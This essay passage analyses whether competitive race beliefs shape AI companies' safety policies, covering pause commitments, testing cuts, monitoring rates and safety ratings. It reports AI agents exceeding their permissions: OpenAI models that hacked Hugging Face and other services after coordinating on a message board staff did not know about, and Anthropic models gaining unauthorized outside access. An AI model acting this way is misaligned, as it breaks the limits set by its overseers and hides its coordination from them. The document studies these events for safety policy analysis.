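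More computing power might not help much with monitoring AI agents, judging by Anthropic's figures. In August 2026 an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by the company's agents before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checked what agents had already done and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human reviewer. Doubling the computing power for monitoring could double the number of flags without people reading any more transcripts. These rates could mean that the automated checks filter out nearly everything harmless, or that people see too little of what goes wrong. METR's doubts about the monitoring make the first explanation harder to accept.

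Racing also makes results harder to check. In November, METR wrote a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic may well be sincere, and keeping such information from rivals could be good for safety. But outsiders then have to take more on trust, although competition gives them more reason for doubt.

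Some failures have little to do with how much a company spends. Anthropic disclosed in an August report that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had to downgrade a verdict it had reached in February. Anthropic already had the filters and was running them for customers, so a bigger budget would have closed this gap only if some of it had paid for someone to check where the filters were on.

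## Release decisions and written safety policies

A company that delays a model's release for safety loses sales and lets rivals catch up, and safety budgets don't include these losses. The economic models predict that a winner-take-all belief should have its clearest effect on these decisions. Some companies' written safety policies describe when they will delay a release, and several make the delay depend on what rivals do.

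### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

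Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. Its effect depends on who the rival is. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI and a second company with the same clause both score 80. Neither can use the other to justify a lower score, because each has to stay above the other. But if a third company releases a dangerous model with a score of 30, both may drop to just above 30, so the least careful frontier company sets the minimum for everyone. The condition about overall risk offers some protection, but it gets easier to meet as the rival does more harm, because a second dangerous model adds less danger once anyone can use the first.

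The clause follows from the belief that somebody else may go ahead anyway and doesn't require any view about how much the winner gets. OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause in its two long posts about its Astra model from August and September 2026.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its original Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up with its progress.

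The promise had always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces it through the earlier versions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. OpenAI's clause, added six months later, is narrower in one respect, because it requires the rival to have released its system.

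Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates its own commitments, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish regular risk reports, and set public but non-binding safety goals. Stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed attempts to steal a model, became recommendations.

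Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for changing the company's rules. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. But Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do.

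In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- **Politics.** The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic saw little federal progress on safety.
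- **Feasibility.** Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. A RAND report described the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible".

According to Williams and Freund's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers a very expensive safeguard or a pause. This is a serious objection to any rule that a company enforces on itself, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals.

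### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to the new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, which could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress (at the 2018 to 2024 rate) into one.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
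- If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment resembles the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model in which a leader with a larger lead can be more careful. The second resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back because the others do. Neither commitment covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic expects and the one in which a promise to wait would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress, so these commitments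 no longer concern a distant future.

Williams and Freund point out that the revision also reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would lead to much the same behaviour if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, it can continue under the new rule, whereas it had to wait under the old one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three scenarios applies.

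Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the revision as a broken promise, and that some now considered all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz called oversimplified but not wrong.

Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest, weaker rule to a stronger one it would not follow. They still saw two losses. A pause would have signalled more credibly than a risk report can that Anthropic considered the danger serious. Other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, might also use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

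In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. This was already true, but that freedom gives rivals much less assurance than a promise to pause.

### Rivals in the other companies' policies

Google DeepMind had stated a similar condition a year earlier, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that some protections do society much less good if only one company has them.

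Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, takes rivals into account less directly. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. That wording might not cover a model that a rival's product already matches, so a careless competitor could weaken Meta's rule without Meta changing it.

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It set its main limits as scores on tests of its own models, such as how often they answer forbidden questions. A rival's conduct doesn't affect those scores, although xAI can still choose how demanding to make the limits.

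OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had written rules that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors' safeguards were weak. Their leaders have said quite different things about how much the winner of the AI race would gain, so these rules seem to come more from distrust of competitors than from winner-take-all beliefs.

### Faster releases in 2025

The clearest example of a company speeding up because of a rival came in January 2025, when DeepSeek's model startled investors. Altman said that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that he would move up some of OpenAI's releases in response (Fortune, 2025). He didn't say that OpenAI would shorten its safety testing, but releasing a model earlier means spending less time on some part of the work.

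On 11 April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes the account of eight people familiar with the process, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to examine new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

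Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's preparedness work, explained that automated tests had helped the company strike "a good balance", The Decoder reported. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI added in its framework update that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up.

This explanation accounts for part of the change. A small update to a familiar model needs less testing than GPT-4 did, and software can run tests in a day that once took people weeks. But the explanation doesn't show why testers thought they had too little time, and automation can't fully replace experts who look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Competition is a plausible cause, since OpenAI was under pressure from Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, but OpenAI didn't cite it.

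OpenAI could have kept most of its tests while giving people less time to think about the results. This would resemble what scientists did in Hill and Stein's survey, where they cut their time far more than their checks.

Several companies also released models before publishing a safety report, or without one. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no separate report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, and a company in a hurry may prefer not to take the time to write one. But without a report, outsiders can't tell whether a company tested carefully. Neither Google nor OpenAI gave competition as the reason.

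### A restricted model

By 2026, AI companies were also holding back some of their most capable models. Anthropic first restricted access to Mythos, its strongest model at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, then released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a senior product executive at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

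A company gives up less with a restricted release than with a full delay, because it can still sell the model to selected customers, learn from how they use it, and use the model for its own research. So restricting Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic would give up some revenue to prevent misuse, but weak evidence that it would slow down in the race to build better models. Nothing suggests that competition caused the restriction.

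### The Hugging Face incident

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named. The agents had been working together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

OpenAI had been monitoring only some of its internal work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) estimates, based on later tests, that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time of the incident would have prevented it. If so, those products had protections that OpenAI's research environment lacked. This fits Trout's prediction that competition leads companies to fund safety work that benefits customers and neglect the rest. Haste is a plausible cause of the gap, but so is an ordinary mistake,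 because a company can easily underestimate the danger of a model that the public can't use.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then let individual projects resume as it secured them. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release.

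On 30 July, Axios reported that Altman had called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He said on a podcast that OpenAI might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. At a security conference the following week, an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

### OpenAI slows Astra

Astra hadn't taken part in the Hugging Face attack. But on 7 August OpenAI announced that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risk.

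OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause was probably over by then, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra had to wait for more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research to those systems first. It also expanded its monitoring and raised its standards for evidence that a model behaves as intended during training.

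Forlini reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during the pause. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The delay could easily have cost more than that. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If the pause had left a tenth of that computing idle, it would have wasted about $190 million. But Altman said OpenAI had moved a significant amount of computing and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View. If so, OpenAI still got some use out of the chips, and the delay mainly hurt its position in the race.

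Altman said OpenAI's strongest models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and improving faster than expected, and that no single incident had caused the pause. He added that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suspected a different motive, arguing that OpenAI wanted an excuse for disappointing its investors. The commenter correctly noted that OpenAI was vague about when the pause had happened, but offered no evidence for the motive. Delaying its best model was also an unlikely way for OpenAI to improve its finances.

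Another explanation is competition for staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but also argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If Freedman is right, competition with other companies helped cause the pause, as it would in a race to the top.

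### Did Anthropic pause?

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI published its details, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios said the two companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic argued that the models hadn't escaped, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. It also thought its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. METR's review two months later weakened the argument about safeguards by attributing the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities.

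The companies' written rules may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI's policy had a threshold for cyber capabilities, which Astra may have crossed. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy in the February revision, as Williams and Freund noted, so a similar test result would not have triggered a similar rule.

At the start of September, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training too. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was already under way on 14 August, when Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two statements may refer to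 different models, but anyone who relied on the August statement would have misunderstood what Anthropic was doing.

A pause that rivals don't know about can reduce the danger from the pausing company's models, but it can't encourage anyone else to slow down. For two weeks or more, OpenAI's staff and the public had reason to think that Anthropic was continuing while OpenAI waited.

The pause also complicates criticism of the February revision. Anthropic paused within six months of dropping its promise to do so, and OpenAI, which had kept a rule requiring it to slow down, also slowed down. At least after a frightening incident, both companies were willing to stop some training for a few weeks, whatever their policies required. A promise to pause matters more when the danger is less vivid or the necessary delay is longer.

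Nolan also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, before the July incidents. This was a real sacrifice, but it didn't necessarily slow Anthropic's progress towards more powerful models, because the engineers came from products, not capability research.

Both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan thought they were now competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself.

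### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and that the safeguards were now good enough for release.

OpenAI supported this with several tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks that a model could avoid by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

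The improvement is large, but a refusal rate of 91.5 percent still means that about one request in 12 gets past the model. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the rest. A perfect score on a test modelled on the last failure is also weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so it did accept a worse product for safety.

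OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". A limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

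OpenAI released the model 27 days after saying it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. We don't know how long the delay was, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date before it slowed down. Even measured from the Hugging Face incident, the delay can't have been much more than two months. The training run that OpenAI held back longest was for future versions of Astra, so some of the delay may affect later models.

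OpenAI said it released Astra when it did because the safeguards were ready. Competition plausibly influenced the timing too. Semafor described OpenAI as "striving to regain the initiative in the AI race", and each week of delay would have given Anthropic and Google more time to court its customers. But OpenAI could have released Astra at the same time simply because its engineers had finished their work. A voluntary government review of new models may also have affected the timing.

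If Semafor was right that OpenAI had lost the initiative, the delay is better evidence for the more-safety hypothesis than a similar delay by a company with a secure lead would be, because OpenAI had something to lose by waiting. But the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's own safety policy required it to act.

### Who blames competition

| Decision | Date | Company's stated reason | Was competition a cause? |
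|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves up releases | January 2025 | DeepSeek's strong new model | Stated |
| OpenAI shortens safety testing | Reported April 2025 | Automated tests | Plausible |
| OpenAI adds its competitor clause | April 2025 | A rival might release a dangerous system | Stated |
| Google and OpenAI release models before or without a report | March–April 2025 | Experimental, or not a frontier model | Plausible |
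| xAI releases Grok 4 before its report | July 2025 | None known | Plausible |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | February 2026 | Rivals would carry on, along with unclear tests, politics and feasibility | Stated |
| Anthropic releases a safer Mythos | June 2026 | Caution about cyber abilities | Unsupported |
| OpenAI pauses some training and slows Astra | July–August 2026 | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | Plausible, through competition for staff |
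| Anthropic pauses some training | Summer 2026 | Two incidents with its own models | Plausible, through competition for reputation |
| OpenAI releases Astra | September 2026 | Safeguards were ready | Plausible |

The companies cited rivals as a reason only when they sped up or loosened a rule, and cited a danger when they slowed down. These may be their real motives, but they are also the most flattering ones. A company that weakens a promise looks better if its competitors forced it to, and one that pauses looks better if it was worried about safety than if it feared losing staff.

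When companies mentioned competition, they referred to what a rival had done or might do, never to how much the winner would get. So a company that expected four or five firms to share the market could have written the same clauses.

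## Comparing beliefs with behaviour across companies and over time

A leader's belief about whether one company will take all the gains from AI could still affect their company's safety work, even if the company never mentions that belief when it explains its decisions. If so, companies whose leaders expect a single winner should behave differently from the rest. The table below shows the public record for the five frontier companies and DeepSeek, whose founder most clearly doubts that a lead can last.

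| Company (leader) | Race belief | Disclosed safety inputs | Release and policy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Strong about countries. Expects several companies to share the market, but told investors in 2023 that nobody would catch the leaders | About 6% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026. No staff total | Held back its first Claude, restricted Mythos, dropped its promise to pause, then paused some training |
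| OpenAI (Altman) | Moderate in public. Its founders privately feared an "AGI dictatorship" | A 20% computing promise in 2023, reportedly broken. One ex-employee's staff estimate from 2024 | Sped up releases and cut testing time in 2025, added a competitor clause, slowed Astra in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Not stated | Growth of its safety team in 2023 and 2024. No size, no computing figure | Released one model about three weeks before its report. Safeguards may depend on rivals |
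| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Thinks latecomers lose a lot. Warns against a single winner but doesn't predict one | No figure for AI safety alone | Opposes slowing down |
| xAI (Musk) | Fears a careless monopoly. Doesn't say how long a lead lasts | Two or three safety staff for most of 2025, by a press report. No computing figure | Released Grok 4 a month before its report |
| DeepSeek (Liang) | Weak. Thinks secrecy protects a lead only briefly | No figure | Lets anyone download its models. No published safety framework |

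The inputs column has the worst gaps, because no two companies disclose the same thing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, tried to fill one of them by asking nine companies how many technical staff worked in each of their safety teams. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number ("10+").

### What the outside ratings measure

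Since the inputs can't be compared directly, the best available substitute is a rating that covers every company. The best-known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then grade the companies in the areas they know best, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six areas, using the American scale on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

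SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, examines only the companies' written safety frameworks. It began in 2024 with marks out of 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that no company had earned more than 4, the level it called strong. SaferAI now gives each framework a percentage score based on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company states how much risk it will accept, and gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The median among 12 companies was 18 percent. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only a little over 50 percent.

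Here are SaferAI's scores beside the Future of Life Institute's last two sets of grades. The earlier set comes from the winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Institute, December 2025 | Institute, July 2026 | Change | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | 20% |
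| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | No framework |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | | No framework |

Anthropic has come first in the institute's ratings since they began. In the first edition in 2024, it got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The indicators have changed since then, so a C in 2024 doesn't mean quite the same as a C in 2026.

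Small differences in score can look large in these rankings. OpenAI lost its C+ over 0.03 points. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but only 0.07 points had separated them in December. xAI's score fell by half a point, which is too much to dismiss as a small difference, though some of the drop may be because the company didn't return the survey this time, and returning it is one of the indicators.

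The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, because companies choose what to publish. Anthropic gets a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the area that covers plans and research for controlling very powerful AI. Six of the nine companies fail that area, so the grades most relevant to catastrophic risk barely distinguish the companies. The institute also bases its grades partly on whether companies endorsed a 2025 statement it promoted, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

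SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company it ranked third behind Anthropic and OpenAI. These scores predate the version of Anthropic's policy that dropped the promise to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the order may have changed.

A company's safety framework can get a better grade while the company promises less. The institute's experts thought Anthropic's new policy was the most detailed of any company's, and they raised its grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B−. In the same edition, one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Someone who used this grade to measure safety investment would conclude that Anthropic had become more cautious in February 2026.

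The companies' ranking also depends on the topic. Stein-Perlman (2025), who ran a third set of ratings called AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 26 percent for planning, Anthropic 14 and OpenAI 0. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic got 35 percent, OpenAI 32, xAI 28 and Google DeepMind 13.

### What six companies can prove

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. For n companies, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and the sum covers all the companies. With six companies, this simplifies to 1 − (sum of d²) / 35.

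By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. One hypothesis predicts a negative correlation and another predicts a positive one, so we count chance correlations in both directions. Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders. Only 24 of these, or 3.3 percent, give a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction. At the next lower possible value, 0.83, the share is 5.8 percent, which is too high to pass. With five companies, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal passes, because chance produces a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction 8 percent of the time.

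Suppose we rank the six leaders by how strongly their statements suggest a belief in winner-take-all outcomes, counting everything they have said about the race, in public or private, between companies or countries. Amodei comes first because of his warnings about a lasting lead and Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors. Musk comes second because he once gave OpenAI almost no chance of catching Google. The middle places are debatable, and Hassabis's place is a guess.

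| Company | Safety rank (institute, July 2026) | Belief rank, all statements | d² | Belief rank after moving Amodei | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **14** | | **34** |

The first ranking gives a correlation of 1 − 14/35, or 0.60, in the direction predicted by the more-safety hypothesis. If we judge Amodei only by what he says in public about rival companies, he drops to fifth, above only Liang, because he expects three or four of them to share the market. The other leaders keep their order, and the correlation falls to 0.03.

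The difference is even larger without DeepSeek, which works under different laws and with fewer resources. Among the remaining five companies, the correlation is 0.30 if Amodei is ranked first and −0.70 if he is ranked last. The first ranking weakly favours the more-safety hypothesis and the second appears to favour the less-safety hypothesis quite strongly, but neither result is significant. Using SaferAI's order instead of the institute's gives 0.40 and −0.60, so the choice of rater matters much less than how we read Amodei's statements.

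Amodei and Musk give similar odds of disaster, but their companies are two points apart on a scale of about four. We can't attribute that difference to a winner-take-all belief, because neither man has clearly said that one company will take everything.

### Comparing each company with its own past

If a leader's race belief drives safety investment, the belief should change first.

The timing at OpenAI doesn't fit the less-safety hypothesis. In April 2025, Altman played down the prize for winning, publicly describing a future in which everyone has great models and a better product is what matters. That same month, OpenAI loosened its safety practices by adding its competitor clause, and the press reported that it had cut its testing time. The hypothesis would hold here only if Altman privately expected a much bigger prize than he admitted, which is possible but can't be checked from his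 speeches.

Altman's statements about danger also changed, mostly after the cuts. The Future of Life Institute contrasts his warnings in 2023, when he asked senators for federal licensing, with his message in 2025. That year he told Congress that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous", and wrote that life through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024. He may have relaxed because the models turned out safer than he had feared, but the sequence is also consistent with him adjusting his views to what his company was already doing.

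Anthropic made its strongest known claim about rival companies in April 2023, when it told investors that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead to catch. Five months later, it tightened its safety commitments by publishing a policy that included a promise to pause. In January 2026, Amodei warned that one country could gain a runaway advantage over others, and in February the company dropped the promise. The institute's staff noted that Amodei's public warnings had sharpened while his company's commitments weakened. The January essay probably didn't cause the February change, since a company is unlikely to rewrite its main safety policy in a month. Both more likely came from the same view of the competition.

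Meta moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 Zuckerberg described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk. In 2025 he began to say that superintelligence might be close and that Meta must not be late, and by July 2026 Meta's rating had improved. This is the best single case for the more-safety hypothesis. But the institute links Meta's new attention to catastrophic risk with a change of leadership in 2025, when Alexandr Wang took over the company's AI work. Before he joined, Wang co-wrote a paper warning that superintelligence could help people make biological weapons. The improvement may therefore owe more to Wang's beliefs about danger than to Zuckerberg's beliefs about the race.

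Musk has said much the same about the danger of AI since 2014, so his beliefs can't explain why xAI's rating fell by about half a point in seven months. The fall followed xAI's merger with SpaceX and the departure of its co-founders, either of which could have weakened its safety work. SaferAI also noticed an earlier retreat. A draft of xAI's safety framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 scored above the draft's limits on hacking tests. xAI left those limits out of the final version in August 2025.

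There is no dated change in belief at Google DeepMind or DeepSeek to compare with the company's behaviour. Hassabis hasn't said how much he thinks the winner would get, and Liang rarely speaks in public. The institute cites a report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval.

The pattern across the larger companies is clearer than any of these individual histories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and the Future of Life Institute points out that leading companies did so "despite calling publicly for a pause". Economic models predict this kind of joint decline when companies react to each other, even if only some leaders believe in a single winner. But the models predict the same decline when every leader simply expects the others to go ahead.

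These histories also leave out the most informative months. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Its July grades therefore include no credit for those pauses.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Leaders' fear of catastrophe fits part of the ranking. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and says he doesn't believe in AGI, and his company came last. Amodei is among the most outspoken about danger, and his company came first. Musk is the obvious exception. The comparison is also partly circular, because one of the institute's indicators is how openly a company's leaders discuss catastrophe. Frightening speeches by a leader therefore raise the company's grade a little even if nothing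 else changes.

The companies at the top of the ratings are also among the leaders in capability. A company with a strong model has more to test and more reason to restrict access, and a delay hurts it less. DeepSeek didn't have one of the ten best models when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, so its low score may partly reflect lower stakes. But competitive position doesn't fully explain how companies behave. Meta's rating improved while it was trying to catch up, and OpenAI slowed Astra when Semafor thought it had lost the initiative.

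Money only partly explains how much companies invest in safety. Google and Meta have enormous advertising profits, yet both score below Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no comparable profits. xAI had plenty of money and computing power when it reportedly employed two or three safety staff. A lack of money may limit the smallest companies, but among the five largest, the share that goes to safety depends on something else.

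Ownership is more promising. Trustees with no financial stake elect most of Anthropic's board, while Musk and Zuckerberg each control their companies. The institute gave Anthropic a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, the same order as its overall ratings. But governance makes up a sixth of the overall score, which accounts for some of the agreement. The founders who expected the most dangerous technology may also have chosen the strictest governance, in which case ownership would be one way their beliefs affected their companies' behaviour.

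New laws could explain changes that happened everywhere at once. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute contrasted China with the United States and Britain, which had passed no comparable regulation of frontier AI. A year later it listed laws in California, New York and Illinois, and noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. These rules may have contributed to Meta's improvement. They can't explain why Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI, since both sell in the same states. Strict local regulation doesn't guarantee a good rating either, as Mistral shows. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. A company could therefore publish more to satisfy a regulator while promising less.

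The hardest explanation to rule out is that leaders decide first and adopt the belief afterwards. A company that has already decided to release faster may tell its staff that "our rivals won't wait" to justify the decision. Statements about the race and safety cuts would then be correlated even if no leader had ever acted on a belief about it. Dates can help show which came first. In 2015, before he had an AI company or any cuts to defend, Altman wrote that somebody would build AI anyway, so he can't have invented that belief to excuse them. Companies' statements about what rivals might do are harder to judge when they appear in the same document as a weakened safety rule, as they did at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

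### The data that would settle it

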